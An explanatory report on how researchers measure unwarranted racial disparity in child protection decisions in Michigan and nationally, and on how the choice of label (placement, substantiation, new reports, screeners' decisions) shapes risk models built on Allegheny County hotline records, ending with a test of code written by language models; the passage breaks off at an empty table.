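If investigators place Black children in foster care more often than White children, they may be treating the two groups differently, or the Black children they see may be in more danger. Records of later harm at home could distinguish between these explanations, but nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was placed in foster care. This is another form of the selective labels problem.

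When agencies assign cases by rotation, researchers can estimate what would have happened to removed children if they had stayed at home. Suppose two investigators receive a similar mix of cases, and one places 6% of the children while the other places 1%. Most of the children whom the first investigator would have removed stay at home under the second, where researchers can observe what happens to them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the same idea in New York City, where courts assign judges almost at random. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants to the release decisions rather than to differences in the risk of pretrial misconduct.

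Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, applied the method to child protection in Michigan. They measured unwarranted disparity, which is the difference in how often workers investigate or place Black and White children who have the same potential for future maltreatment at home. The measure includes any effect of race itself and the effect of things that go along with race, such as poverty.

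Michigan's hotline gives each call to the screener who has waited longest since their last one. Screeners accept about 60% of calls, and local offices then rotate the accepted cases among their investigators. But sexual abuse cases tend to go to experienced investigators, and a new report about a recently investigated child often goes back to the same investigator, so Baron and colleagues removed both kinds of case. That left 206,570 calls answered by 162 screeners from 2017 to 2019, and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators from 2008 to 2019.

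### Extrapolating to a worker who removes nobody

In the main analysis, a child has "potential for future maltreatment" if they would be the subject of a new investigation within six months if left at home. The records show this for every child who stayed at home, but not for the children in foster care.

Now imagine an investigator who leaves every child at home. Because assignment is nearly random, this person's cases would resemble everyone else's, and the share with a new investigation would equal the average potential among all investigated children. Baron and colleagues call the equivalent hotline screener "supremely negligent". No such worker exists, so they extrapolate from real ones, separately for Black and White children:

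1. Calculate each investigator's placement rate.
2. Calculate how many of the children whom that investigator left at home had a new investigation within six months.
3. Plot the second figure against the first, and fit a line through the points.
4. Read the value of the line where the placement rate is zero.

In an invented example, three investigators place 6%, 3% and 1% of children outside the home. Of the children they leave at home, 15%, 16% and 16.7% respectively are investigated again. The line through these points reaches 17% at a placement rate of zero, so an estimated 17% of all the children would be investigated again if none were placed.

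Among investigated children in Michigan, the estimated risk was higher for White children (17.5%) than for Black children (15.5%). Applying the same procedure to screeners, using the share of each screener's calls that ended in placement, also gave a higher estimate for White children (14.1%) than for Black children (12.9%) across all calls.

Once the average potential is known, a short formula gives the placement rate among children who have that potential:

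placement rate given potential = 1 − (share who stayed home and had a new investigation) / (average potential)

Investigators placed 4.2% of Black children in foster care, and 14.5% of the others had a new investigation, so 0.958 × 0.145, or 13.9%, of all Black children stayed home and had one. The average potential is 15.5%, so the remaining 1.6 percentage points must be children in foster care, who make up about 10% of all Black children with potential. The same calculation for White children gives about 6%. Baron and colleagues do the calculation for each investigator, adjust for area and year, and average the results, which gives 13.4% for Black children and 7.6% for White children. Both versions depend on a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in the average potential changes the answer a lot.

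### Results from Michigan

The table gives the estimated disparities in percentage points. A positive number means that workers acted more often on cases involving Black children.

| Decision | All children | Children with potential | Children without potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener accepts the call | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Investigator places the child | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Call ends in placement | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

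Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in placement than calls about White children with the same potential. The 55% is the 1.1-point gap divided by the average placement rate for all calls, 2.0%. Without adjustment, the gap was 0.9 points (2.6% against 1.7%). Adjusting for potential widens the gap because the White children had more potential.

Screeners contribute to the final gap by sending more Black children to investigators. Among children with potential, screeners account for 0.3 points of the gap, which is the 3.8-point gap in screening multiplied by the 7.6% placement rate for investigated White children. Investigators account for the other 3.7 points, which is their 5.8-point gap multiplied by the share of calls about Black children with potential that screeners accept, about 63%. For all children together, screeners account for 13% or 19% of the gap, depending on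 which group's rates are used as weights.

Among calls about children with potential for future maltreatment, 8.5% of those about Black children led to foster care placement, compared with 4.5% of those about White children. Baron and colleagues see this difference as possible under-protection of White children. They rely on earlier Michigan research, which found that foster care reduced later maltreatment and criminal convictions and improved schooling for children whose placement depended on which investigator they got. Foster care may work less well in other places. They calculate that lowering Black children's placement rate to that of White children with the same potential would widen the gap in adult convictions by 10%. On the New York Fed's blog, Emanuel, Baron and colleagues (2023) suggest reducing the placement disparity by offering more Black families services that aim to prevent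 maltreatment while keeping the family together.

The disparity is much larger among children with potential, but only about 14% of calls involve them. When each gap is weighted by the size of its group, children with potential account for about 0.55 points of the overall gap and children without potential for about 0.43 points. Nearly half of the overall gap may therefore come from children who would have had no new investigation, which qualifies the claim that the disparity is concentrated among children with potential. However, the estimate for children without potential is too imprecise to rule out zero.

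Investigators also seemed more reluctant to remove children of their own race. Among children with potential, White investigators placed Black children 8.4 points more often than White children, while Black investigators placed them 5.7 points less often. After the researchers accounted for other characteristics, such as working in an urban county, the difference between the two groups of investigators fell from 14.1 points to 8.4 and was no longer statistically significant. Using a further statistical model, the researchers attributed most of the disparity to racial preferences or mistaken beliefs about risk. Accurate beliefs would have led investigators to place White children more often, because their measured risk was higher.

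### Does the design hold up?

If assignment is close to random, strict and lenient workers should receive similar cases. Baron and colleagues tested whether the characteristics of children and cases predicted how strict the assigned worker was. They did not (the p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.18), although the same characteristics strongly predicted the workers' decisions. To keep the comparison clean, the study excluded repeat reports within a year, which removed 129,701 calls. The results therefore provide little information about the families with the most frequent contact, for whom a risk model has the most history to use.

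Many studies that use lenient and strict workers also assume monotonicity, which means that a strict worker would place every child a lenient one would, and some others. This is doubtful, since one investigator may worry most about drugs and another about bruises. The Michigan study does not rely on this assumption, because it estimates average risk, not the effect of placement. It does require the average relationship between placement rates and new investigations to be regular enough to extrapolate to a placement rate of zero. If stricter investigators are also better at recognising danger, the relationship may be curved, which a quadratic can fit.

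The extrapolation is short because many workers place almost nobody. Linear, quadratic and local fits gave similar estimates. Baron and colleagues also calculated Manski-style bounds, which need no fitted line, and these put the investigators' overall disparity between 1.2 and 2.1 points. The estimate for children with potential, 5.8 points, is much less certain. Its standard error is 2.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 10.3.

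A more serious concern is that workers may affect later investigations in ways other than placement, which would violate the exclusion restriction. For example, an investigator might frighten a parent into changing or refer the family to a parenting class. However, investigators recommended services without removal in only 6.8% of cases, and few families seem to accept such offers. To eliminate the overall disparity, contact with an investigator would have to lower Black children's potential for later maltreatment by about five points and raise White children's by about five, which seems unlikely. The test for screeners found little effect of accepting a call on later maltreatment, but it is weaker because its standard error of three points is larger than the difference in risk between Black and White children.

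### Misrecorded race

Investigators record a child's race themselves, and the Michigan study included only children they had recorded as Black or White. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, checked these entries against school records, in which parents state their child's race, and matched about 96% of the investigated children. The published chapter by Baron and colleagues reports that investigators misclassified 8% to 9% of Black and White children, and the draft shows that investigators recorded most of these children as multiracial or "other".

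Using the race parents reported, the disparity among investigated children with potential was 8.3 points. Using the race investigators entered, about 6.2 points would have been visible and 2.0 points (24%) hidden. The misclassified children had fewer new investigations than the others, so the data do not support the suspicion that investigators reclassified high-risk Black children to conceal how often they removed them. An agency that audits a risk model using only the race in its own files could still miss part of a real disparity.

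### National estimates

Federal data do not identify individual investigators, so a national study cannot compare lenient and strict ones. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) instead uses bounds on the share of children in foster care who would have had a new investigation had they stayed at home. The lower bound is the share among children who did stay at home, and the upper bound is 100 percent. The study covers 23.5 million investigations in 45 states between 2008 and 2020.

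The resulting disparity lies between 0.17 and 1.66 points. The headline figure of 1.22 points is an average over all the combinations of risk that the bounds allow, treating them as equally likely. It is 42% larger than the 0.86 points from an ordinary regression that controls for recorded characteristics. As in Michigan, the gap is larger among children with potential for maltreatment (3.6 points) than among the rest (0.69 points).

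The disparity varies between states in direction as well as size. In California it was 4.80 points, but in eight states, including Alabama at −1.39, workers placed White children more often than Black children with the same potential. In a later version, Baron and colleagues find that the Black share of the population and the racial makeup of caseworkers help to predict a state's disparity. The national disparity also fell from 1.9 points in 2008 to 0.76 in 2020, mainly because workers placed Black children less often. Models trained on placements in California and Alabama could therefore learn opposite biases, and a model trained on older records could learn a larger gap than workers now produce.

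### Later investigations as a benchmark

All these estimates depend on how well a new investigation stands in for maltreatment. Baron and colleagues chose this measure partly because the first investigator does not decide whether someone makes a new report or whether a screener accepts it. If they had used a later substantiation instead, the same investigator might have judged the family again.

But a new investigation still happens only if someone calls and a screener accepts the call, and the same study finds that screeners accept calls about Black children more readily. The benchmark is therefore a label with some of the bias that the researchers want to measure. They acknowledge this and argue that it makes their estimates of the disparity too low. If people report Black families too readily, some safe Black children count as having potential. Investigators rarely place safe children,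 so including them lowers the placement rate of the Black group and makes the measured disparity smaller.

This argument works for false alarms but is less certain if the extra reports are true. Suppose that 20% of children in each racial group would suffer maltreatment at home, and that investigators place 10% of these children and 2% of the others, regardless of race. Suppose new investigations pick up 70% of the maltreated Black children, 60% of the maltreated White children, and 5% of the other children in each group. Among children with a recorded potential for maltreatment, the placement rate would then be 8.2% for Black children and 8.0% for White children. Among children without one, it would be 2.6% and 2.8%. Better detection in Black families would still make the overall disparity look too low, but it would also create a false gap of 0.2 points among children with a recorded potential,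 far smaller than the 5.8-point gap in Michigan.

The bias could also go the other way. *Reducing racial disparities in foster care might endanger Black children*, an opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites a paper that found no evidence that Black children are over-reported relative to harms recorded outside child protection. If agencies miss more maltreatment in Black families, the benchmark understates the risk to Black children and overstates the unwarranted disparity.

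Baron and colleagues found similar disparities in Michigan whether the first report came from a professional or someone else. This is only partly reassuring, because the benchmark depends on who makes the next report. Their Michigan results were also very similar when they used later substantiations or later placements instead of new investigations as the outcome.

Baron and colleagues' national bounds, however, give a disparity of 1.22 points when risk is measured by new investigations, 0.92 by substantiations and 0.64 by placements. Label bias could produce this pattern. If workers place Black children too readily, a measure of risk based on placements will overstate those children's risk and make the disparity look smaller. But the bounds for Michigan alone also fall by about half, from 1.03 to 0.50, even though the comparison of investigators there showed little change. The bounds may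 work badly for rare outcomes. Few children who stay at home enter foster care within six months, so the bounds depend mostly on the children already in care, whose outcomes at home are unknown.

Edwards (2025), in *Bias, risk, racism*, objects to dividing inequality into risk and bias because it implies that the part due to risk is legitimate. A family's risk may reflect segregation or poverty that earlier discrimination helped cause. Baron and colleagues say they hold such causes fixed to isolate what the agency could change. A low unwarranted disparity would therefore mean that workers respond similarly to similar recorded risk, but it would not show whether the difference in risk is fair.

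### From workers' decisions to a trained model

In the companion paper on race, Baron and colleagues also trained separate models for Black and White children to predict a new investigation within six months. The training data included only investigated children who had stayed at home, and the features included age, county, the type of allegation and the number of earlier investigations. The models recommended placement for children whose predicted risk was above a threshold.

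Baron and colleagues set the thresholds at 29.9% for White children and 24.2% for Black children to match the investigators' actual placement rates. With these thresholds, the disparity among investigated children with potential was 4.0 points, compared with 5.8 for the investigators. At least some of the remaining gap comes from the thresholds, because they reproduce the existing difference in placement rates. Lowering the White threshold to 28.6% removed the gap.

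That correction covers only children who reach an investigator. Because screeners refer more Black children for investigation, equal treatment after screening still leaves a racial gap across all calls. To close that gap, the model would have to recommend placement for 7.5% of investigated White children with potential and 7.0% of Black children with potential, which requires a White threshold of 28.0%. A lower threshold would also lead to the removal of more White children without potential, because the model cannot predict potential perfectly. These results come from simulations, and field trials are needed to measure how real tools affect disparities.

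Because this model was trained on new investigations, its results do not show what would happen if the label were placement or substantiation. In the Michigan estimates, placement measured against the benchmark has a sensitivity of 13.4% for Black children and 7.6% for White children, and a specificity of 97.1% and 97.9%, respectively. Low sensitivity is expected because most new investigations do not involve danger that would justify removal. The difference between the groups matters more, because a model that reproduced the placement rates would give investigated Black children a higher average score than White children (4.2% against 3.0%), even though the White children were more likely to have a new investigation if they stayed at home.

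A real model might inherit less of the disparity than this suggests. In Michigan, adjusting for recorded features of the child and the case only reduced the investigators' gap from 1.7 to 1.6 points, so investigators seem to treat Black and White children differently even when their records look alike. A model without race as a feature must give children with identical records the same score, so it could learn this difference only to the extent that other features, such as county, reveal race. Rotation should also keep differences in investigators' strictness from distorting the ranking, but it would not remove a bias that most investigators share.

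There is less evidence on substantiation. Baron and colleagues do not estimate the disparity in substantiation itself, even though Michigan investigators must substantiate a case before they can recommend placement. But a label such as "substantiated within two years" would depend on whether a screener accepts the next report. The five-point gap in screening is about 8% of the average acceptance rate, so if nothing else differed, the label would be about 8% more common for Black children with the same potential. Investigators could then increase or reduce this difference.

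None of these papers trains a model on placement or substantiation and compares its scores with the estimated potential, though the Michigan data would allow it. Researchers could train one model on each label, set each to flag the same number of children, and use the cases of the most lenient investigators to estimate how often each model flags Black and White children with the same potential. They would still be comparing one agency label with another, because potential would still be defined as a new investigation.

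## Modelling experiments on past hotline records

Researchers have trained models with different labels on the same hotline records from Allegheny County and compared which families each model ranks highest. With real records, they can tell whether two labels produce different rankings but not which ranking is closer to the truth, because nobody knows which of the children had suffered maltreatment. Several of these studies therefore add simulations in which the researchers set the true outcomes, and those results apply to a real hotline only as far as the simulation resembles it.

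### Scoring the reports that screeners closed

De-Arteaga and colleagues used 83,311 reports about 47,305 children that the county received between 2010 and 2014. Each report came with over 800 features, including the family's demographics, behavioural health records, and past contact with the county prison and public welfare. The researchers kept only the first report about each child in those years, so their results provide little evidence about repeat reports, where a family's history with the agency probably matters most.

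They trained two models on three quarters of these reports. One predicted whether a screener would accept the report. The other predicted whether the child would enter placement within two years, and it could learn only from accepted reports, because the data include no placement outcome for the rest.

On the real data, the placement model gave relatively low scores to reports that screeners would almost certainly close, so its scores largely agreed with those of the model predicting screeners' decisions. The placement model was trained without the outcomes of closed reports, so it could have extrapolated badly and given them high scores. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both models were trained on data from the same agency. If screeners and investigators react to the same entries in a family's file, the scores will agree whether or not those entries indicate danger.

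The researchers then tried their compromise between zero-coding and dropping by entering a 0 for every report with less than a 5% predicted chance of acceptance. The new model gave these reports somewhat lower scores, but its overall accuracy did not change. Giving extra weight to accepted reports of kinds that screeners usually close made no difference either. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is probably because they had so few labels to add.

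Models trained only on accepted reports failed to extrapolate only when the researchers altered the data. The researchers kept the real decision and outcome for reports with more than a 90% predicted chance of acceptance, and changed every other report to a closed one with no placement. In the altered data, therefore, screeners never closed a report on a child who would enter placement. A model trained only on accepted reports misjudged many of the closed ones, and adding closed reports to the training data, labelled as no placement, largely corrected this. The usual test, on reports with a visible outcome, did not reveal the problem.

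The correction was bound to help here because the researchers had set up the experiment so that every added zero was correct. The experiment shows that a placement model can fail on closed reports and still pass the usual test, but it does not show that Allegheny's data had this problem.

### Combining placement with screeners' decisions

Placement is also a narrow label, because a child can be in danger without needing to leave home. An agency can often reduce the danger by offering the family services. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* warns that screeners who rely on a placement score may mainly investigate families whom the agency will later separate. Parents might then see the agency as an adversary, and children could miss out on services that would have protected them.

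The study used 46,544 reports from the same county and years, again the first for each child. The researchers trained one model on placement within two years and another on the screeners' decisions. They tested both on outcomes not used to train either model, namely whether the investigating worker substantiated the allegation and whether the agency offered services. All these outcomes exist only for accepted reports, so the researchers ranked the accepted reports by score and calculated what share of the highest-scoring ones had each outcome. They consider cut-offs of about 25% to 35% the most realistic, because the county could investigate about 40% of reports and accepted many based on the call alone.

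The placement model did poorly at ranking substantiated cases and families offered services. The model trained to imitate screeners did much better on both, but much worse at identifying the children who entered placement. Changing the label therefore changes which families are ranked highest, even when the reports and features are the same.

The researchers interpret this as evidence that screeners respond to kinds of risk that placement does not capture. That is plausible, but agency staff also decide whether to substantiate a report and provide services. An investigator who reads the same file as the screener may be swayed by the same history. The imitation model would then predict substantiation well because the two workers think alike, even if both are wrong about the family.

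To get the strengths of both models, the researchers built a combined label in three steps:

1. They trained a model to predict the screener's decision, and picked out reports where it gave one decision at least a 95% chance.
2. They checked that the prediction did not depend on one or two workers. Different shifts receive different calls, so a "consistent" decision might reflect only the habits of whoever worked at night. The check estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. A report passed if many workers had influenced its prediction and at least 80% of that influence pointed the same way, or if no worker had any noticeable influence.
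3. Reports that passed took the screener's decision as their label, and the others kept their placement outcome.

Under the combined label, if screeners accept 97 of every 100 reports with a certain kind of record, an accepted report counts as a 1 even if the child stayed at home and the investigator found nothing. If screeners accept only 70 of every 100, an accepted report counts as a 1 only if the child was then placed outside the home.

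A model trained on this label found considerably more substantiated cases and more families offered services than the placement model did, and it predicted placement about as well. The result hardly changed when the researchers replaced the neural networks with logistic regression, which agencies often prefer because staff can understand it more easily. When they relaxed the consistency checks, so that more reports took the screener's decision as their label, the model predicted placement less well but improved on the other two outcomes. How much weight to give screeners therefore depends on which outcomes the agency most wants to predict.

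### Race under the three labels

Reports involving at least one Black child made up 40.5% of all reports and 46.1% of accepted ones. The researchers published the share of such reports among the top-scoring quarter for each model. From these shares one can calculate how often each model would flag a report:

| Model's label | Share of top quarter involving a Black child | Reports involving a Black child that the model flags | Other reports that the model flags |
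|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | 48.8% | 30.1% | 21.5% |
| Combined | 50.0% | 30.9% | 21.0% |
| Screener's decision | 51.9% | 32.1% | 20.2% |

All three models flag reports involving Black children more often than other reports. The gap is widest for the model that copies the screeners and narrowest for the placement model, with the combined model in between. Among accepted reports alone, the placement and combined models switch order, with Black children involved in 52.4% of the reports in the placement model's top quarter and 50.9% of those in the combined model's. The researchers conclude that the combined label would probably neither worsen nor reduce racial bias.

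That conclusion concerns only the change from one label to another. If screeners and the workers who decide on placement share a bias, both labels will contain it, and the comparison will show little difference. The shares also do not show how much of the gap reflects real differences in danger, which would require knowing what happened to the children at home.

### When every worker makes the same mistake

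The combined label improves on placement only if, among the reports where screeners agree, their decisions match the real danger more often than placement does. The researchers prove this condition is sufficient, but no one can check it on hotline data. They used a simulation to see what happens when the condition fails.

The simulation used records from a hospital emergency department, with patients' vital signs as the features, and no child protection data. The researchers defined a patient as truly needing priority if the hospital admitted them, they were over 65, or they reported severe pain. They trained one model only on hospital admission, which stands in for placement because it captures only part of the need. They trained another on a combined label that used the decisions of 20 imaginary triage workers. Because the researchers had defined the true need, they could calculate each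 model's true AUC.

| How the imaginary workers decide | AUC, admission label | AUC, combined label |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate for most patients, random for some | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

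The combined label did no harm in the first four cases. When half the workers turned women away, the workers' decisions conflicted, so the model did not use them. When a single worker was responsible, the check on individual influence excluded that worker's decisions. A bias shared by all workers also stayed out of the label as long as it left some uncertainty about the decision. In the last case the workers agreed completely, so the label counted their agreement as knowledge, and the model learned to predict that women never need priority.

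Using admission alone was safer in that case, but only because the researchers gave the model data on what happened to the women whom workers had turned away. When they withheld those outcomes, which are also missing at a hotline, the admission model's AUC also fell, to 0.695, compared with 0.594 for the combined model.

The researchers suggest that one warning sign is a large change in how often the model selects each group. Switching to the combined label moved the gap between women and men by 59 percentage points in the last case, but also by 10 to 21 points in the three milder cases, where accuracy did not suffer. A change is therefore only a reason to investigate. In Allegheny's data, the corresponding change by race was about 1.3 points, so the combined label is unlikely to have added an extreme racial bias like the one in the simulation. This does not rule out a bias that placement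 already contained.

Screeners may agree about a kind of report because they have learned that it is dangerous, because they share a false belief, or because a rule gives them no choice. Nebraska used to require screeners to accept all reports about young children from medical professionals, which would have produced nearly perfect agreement. A combined label would have counted all those reports as high-risk, although the agreement came from the rule.

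Records of decisions look the same in all three cases. If screeners almost always accept a kind of report that the placement model scores low, the screeners may be overestimating the danger to those families, or they may be noticing dangers that rarely lead to placement. A second screener's judgment of the same report would not show which explanation is right either, because it would again measure only agreement.

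A report can pass the consistency test only if its recorded features predict the decision almost perfectly, whatever the caller said. These are the reports where the family's file most influenced the decision, or at least closely tracked whatever did. If screeners accept nearly every report about families with long histories, the combined label will treat a long history as a sign of danger. Whether that is a mistake depends on how well history predicts maltreatment, which neither the decisions nor the placements can show independently.

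### When an investigation changes the outcome

A label can also mislead because the agency's help worked. Suppose 40% of families of one kind would be reported again within six months if screeners closed the first report, and an investigation, with the services that follow, lowers this to 15%. If screeners investigate 80 of every 100 such families, 20 will be reported again (12 of the 80 and 8 of the other 20). A model trained on all the records will predict a risk of 20% for these families. It will rank them below another kind that screeners never investigate and that has a 25% risk, although the first kind is in more danger without help.

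In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with over 30,000 Allegheny reports. Their label was a new report within six months, which, unlike placement, is available for both accepted and closed reports. However, the accepted reports show only what happened after an investigation.

The experiments compared two models. The observational model was trained on every report, as is standard practice. The counterfactual model was trained only on closed reports and is meant to predict the chance of a new report if the screener closes the current one. A placement model, by contrast, can be trained only on accepted reports, because the agency investigates before placing a child.

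*How to judge the two models.* Comparing scores with what happened to every family favours the observational model, since it was trained to predict exactly that. Using only closed reports ignores the families whom screeners thought most worth investigating. Coston and colleagues therefore used doubly robust estimation, which combines two helper models. One predicts the outcome if the report is closed, and the other predicts the chance that a screener accepts it. Each report then gets an estimated outcome:

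accepted report: predicted outcome

closed report: predicted outcome + (actual outcome − predicted outcome) / chance of being closed

In the example above, suppose the helper model predicts a risk of 30% for the first kind of family, when the true figure is 40%. Screeners closed 20 of the 100 reports. The prediction implies 6 new reports among these 20, but there were 8. Because the closed reports also stand in for the 80 accepted ones of the same kind, the method divides the extra 2 by the 20% chance of being closed, which gives 10. Adding this to the 30 predicted for all 100 families gives the true figure of 40. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either helper model is right.

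The comparison between the two Allegheny models came out differently under each of the three evaluation methods. The observational model looked better when judged against the recorded outcomes, and the two looked equally good on closed reports alone. The counterfactual model looked better when judged with doubly robust estimates, as it ranked families more accurately and gave scores close to the estimated risks. The observational model's scores were too low for both Black and White children.

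Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found that about 25% of the reports in the same data led to a new one within six months. The rate would have been an estimated 30% if screeners had closed every report and 20% if they had investigated every one. Investigating ten families thus appears to prevent about one new report on average.

These estimates assume no unmeasured confounding, which Coston and colleagues acknowledge cannot be tested. They had better data than many studies, including the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger, but these ratings summarise a call only crudely. If screeners accepted the more alarming calls within each recorded profile, the closed reports were safer than they looked, the counterfactual model's scores would also be too low, and the real benefit of investigation would be larger than estimated. However,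 fewer new reports may not mean that children are safer, because once a case is open, a teacher with a new concern may call the caseworker instead of the hotline.

Some of the evidence does not depend on that assumption. The researchers checked how well each model, trained only on new reports, could pick out the children who later entered placement and the families accepted for services:

| Outcome | AUC, observational model | AUC, counterfactual model |
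|---|---|---|
| Placement | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Acceptance for services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The observational model did worse than chance and tended to rank families who received services below those who did not. If screeners had used it to accept half of all reports, they would have closed nearly half of the reports about children who entered placement, compared with 27% under the counterfactual model. The observational model may have done poorly partly because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom people would report, so a model trained to predict new reports can give these children low risk scores.

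This comparison uses the workers' decisions as the standard, and Coston and colleagues say they assume social workers are competent at assessing risk. It is good evidence that the observational model would reverse much of what the agency does now. It can't show that the agency's choices were correct, and a model with the same biases as the workers would also do well on it.

### Fairness checks on outcomes that treatment has changed

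Ignoring the effect of an investigation can also distort a fairness audit. Coston and colleagues give the example of a model that perfectly predicts which pupils would fail an exam without tutoring. Only boys can attend the tutoring, and everyone who attends passes. When the model is checked against the exam results, its correct predictions about the tutored boys look like false alarms, because those boys passed with the tutor's help.

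Something similar happened with the Allegheny data. The counterfactual model's errors seemed to differ by race when the researchers compared its scores with recorded outcomes. This was because screeners accepted reports about Black children more often, and investigation then lowered the number of new reports. The difference disappeared in the doubly robust estimates.

The researchers used invented data to test what happens if a developer tries to correct such a difference. In a population of 100,000, two groups had the same risk without treatment, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other received a treatment that removed 90% of the risk. The original model was equally accurate for both groups. The researchers then adjusted its scores until the error rates measured on the observed outcomes were equal. Among people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment, the average score fell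 from 0.50 in both groups to 0.42 in the more-treated group and 0.36 in the less-treated group, so the adjustment did more harm to the group that had received less help.

Coston and colleagues prove that equal error rates on observed outcomes imply equal error rates on the outcomes that would occur without treatment only if several quantities happen to balance, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their estimate of the size of the harm depends on the simulation, though the proof does not. They did not run the adjustment experiment on the child protection data, where the base rates and error rates were already balanced by race.

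### Choosing placement for a model of newborns

Some models score children before anyone has reported them. In a master's dissertation at Auckland University of Technology, *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models*, Dinh (2021) examines one that a US jurisdiction intended to use to offer support to families with new babies. Its developers used the records of 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015. The model predicts placement by the child's third birthday, using 459 features from birth records, courts, jails, homelessness services and earlier child protection files.

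Dinh asks whether using placement as a proxy for maltreatment can create racial disparity in the predictions. In the health programme used for comparison, which selected patients by predicted spending, Black patients got lower scores than equally ill White patients because they had lower costs. Placement could cause the opposite error. If workers remove Black children more readily at the same level of danger, as the Michigan study suggests, a placement model would score Black newborns too high. Where workers overlook danger in some families, it would score those children too low.

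The developers tried new reports, case openings, all placements, and placements for physical abuse as labels, with follow-up periods of one to three years. They chose placement by age three partly because the model predicted it more accurately. They also argued that it reflects serious harm early in life and that timely help can prevent it. Deaths would have been a more objective outcome but were too rare to train on, and no usable data on actual abuse and neglect existed.

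Accuracy is a poor reason to prefer one proxy to another, because a label can be easy to predict either when it closely tracks danger or when workers base the decision on the same records that the model uses. The finished model had an AUC of 0.924 for placement. The 5% of children with the highest scores included 54% of those who later entered placement. About one in five children in that top group entered placement, compared with roughly one in 55 of all children. These figures don't measure how many of the other four in five were in danger, or how many children in danger had low scores.

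The developers left race out because including it did not improve overall accuracy. Dinh points out that they gave no evidence on whether the model worked equally well for each racial group, with or without race as an input. Court, jail and child protection records may partly reveal race anyway. Mistakes have milder consequences for this tool than for one used at a hotline, though, because a high score leads to an offer of intensive support and families can opt out.

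### Predictors that are complete only for some families

The features can be biased as well as the label. An American agency can often see the medical claims of a family on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but not those of a family with private insurance. A parent who received mental health treatment through private insurance then has a 0 in the data, just like a parent who received none. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) study this problem in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*. The writer Virginia Eubanks had raised it earlier in a critique of Allegheny's screening tool.

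In an invented example, a publicly insured group and a privately insured group are equally large. In each, 20% of parents have had a certain treatment. The true risk is 30% for their children and 10% for the others, so the average risk is 14% in both groups. The agency's data contain 90% of the treatments in the publicly insured group but only 30% of those in the privately insured group.

| | Publicly insured | Privately insured |
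|---|---|---|
| Parents who had the treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Parents with the treatment on record | 18% | 6% |
| True average risk | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Average predicted risk | 15.1% | 12.9% |

The model predicts a 30% risk for families with a recorded treatment. It predicts 11.8% for the rest, because nearly one in ten of them had a treatment that the data missed. An agency that investigated everyone with a recorded treatment would investigate three times as many publicly insured families, even though the two groups are equally at risk and every label is correct.

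The missing entries also weaken the apparent effect of the treatment, from 20 percentage points to about 18. Akpinar and colleagues prove that this shrinkage always occurs in their basic linear model, where a single feature has the same true distribution in both groups. Restoring the true effect would slightly widen the gap between the average predictions in the example. With risks of 30% and 10%, they would be 13.6% and 11.2%. In their experiments, using the true effects could also produce less fair results than using the distorted ones, because the families being scored still have incomplete records.

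Standard methods for missing data usually rely on a marker showing which entries are missing, but a 0 in these records has no such marker. The researchers propose other corrections, which had some success. Under their theory, incomplete records can either narrow or widen a gap between groups, but in their tests on real data the gap usually widened. The size of the effect in a given hotline model depends on which features the developers use and how strongly the model relies on them.

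Unlike label bias, this problem would remain even if developers had a perfect record of maltreatment. It can also add to label bias. A family that uses public services has a fuller file and meets more professionals who might report it, so both the predictors and the label would raise its score.

### Asking language models to build the model

Analysts now often ask large language models to write their modelling code. Zhang and Coston tested whether that code would account for the effect of past investigations. For the child protection task, they supplied synthetic records with a screening rate and an average risk without investigation that resembled Allegheny's. The prompt described the data, including the services that followed an investigation, and asked for a model to inform the screening of new reports. They judged an answer correct if its code estimated the risk for a family whose report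 is closed, for example by training only on closed reports. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 attempts for each version of the prompt.

| What the prompt added | Correct code, six models tested in August 2026 | Correct code, five newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 23% |
| An explanation that screening may protect children, and how screeners would use the score | 51% | 100% |
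| The exact target, the assumption it needs and the method | 99% | 100% |

Without the added explanation, even the newer models usually wrote the observational model that had done badly in Allegheny. Most of the exceptions came from two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, which was correct in 24 of 30 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1, which was correct in 7 of 30. In 57% of the newer models' answers, the text described the problem but the code did not solve it, though most of these answers included a warning that their predictions reflected past screening practice.

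The researchers assessed the code without running it, so the experiment needed no invented outcomes. It covers only one of the choices that go into a label. Code judged correct would still predict new reports rather than maltreatment, so its predictions would reflect all the differences in who gets reported.

Another version of the prompt told the language models to train only on closed reports, without mentioning the assumption that makes this valid. Nearly all the code was then correct, but only 54 of the newer models' 150 answers named any assumption behind the method. An analyst who relied on the other 96 would have had no warning about unmeasured confounding.

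## What deployed and planned tools were trained to predict

An agency's description of its score does not always state which label the developers used. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page, describes the county's score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Another county page with the same title describes it as the long-term likelihood of "future involvement in child welfare". In a review of research on the tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states that the actual label is whether a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years.

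The labels of four tools appear below. Two of them are substantiation findings.

| Tool | When it scores a child | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
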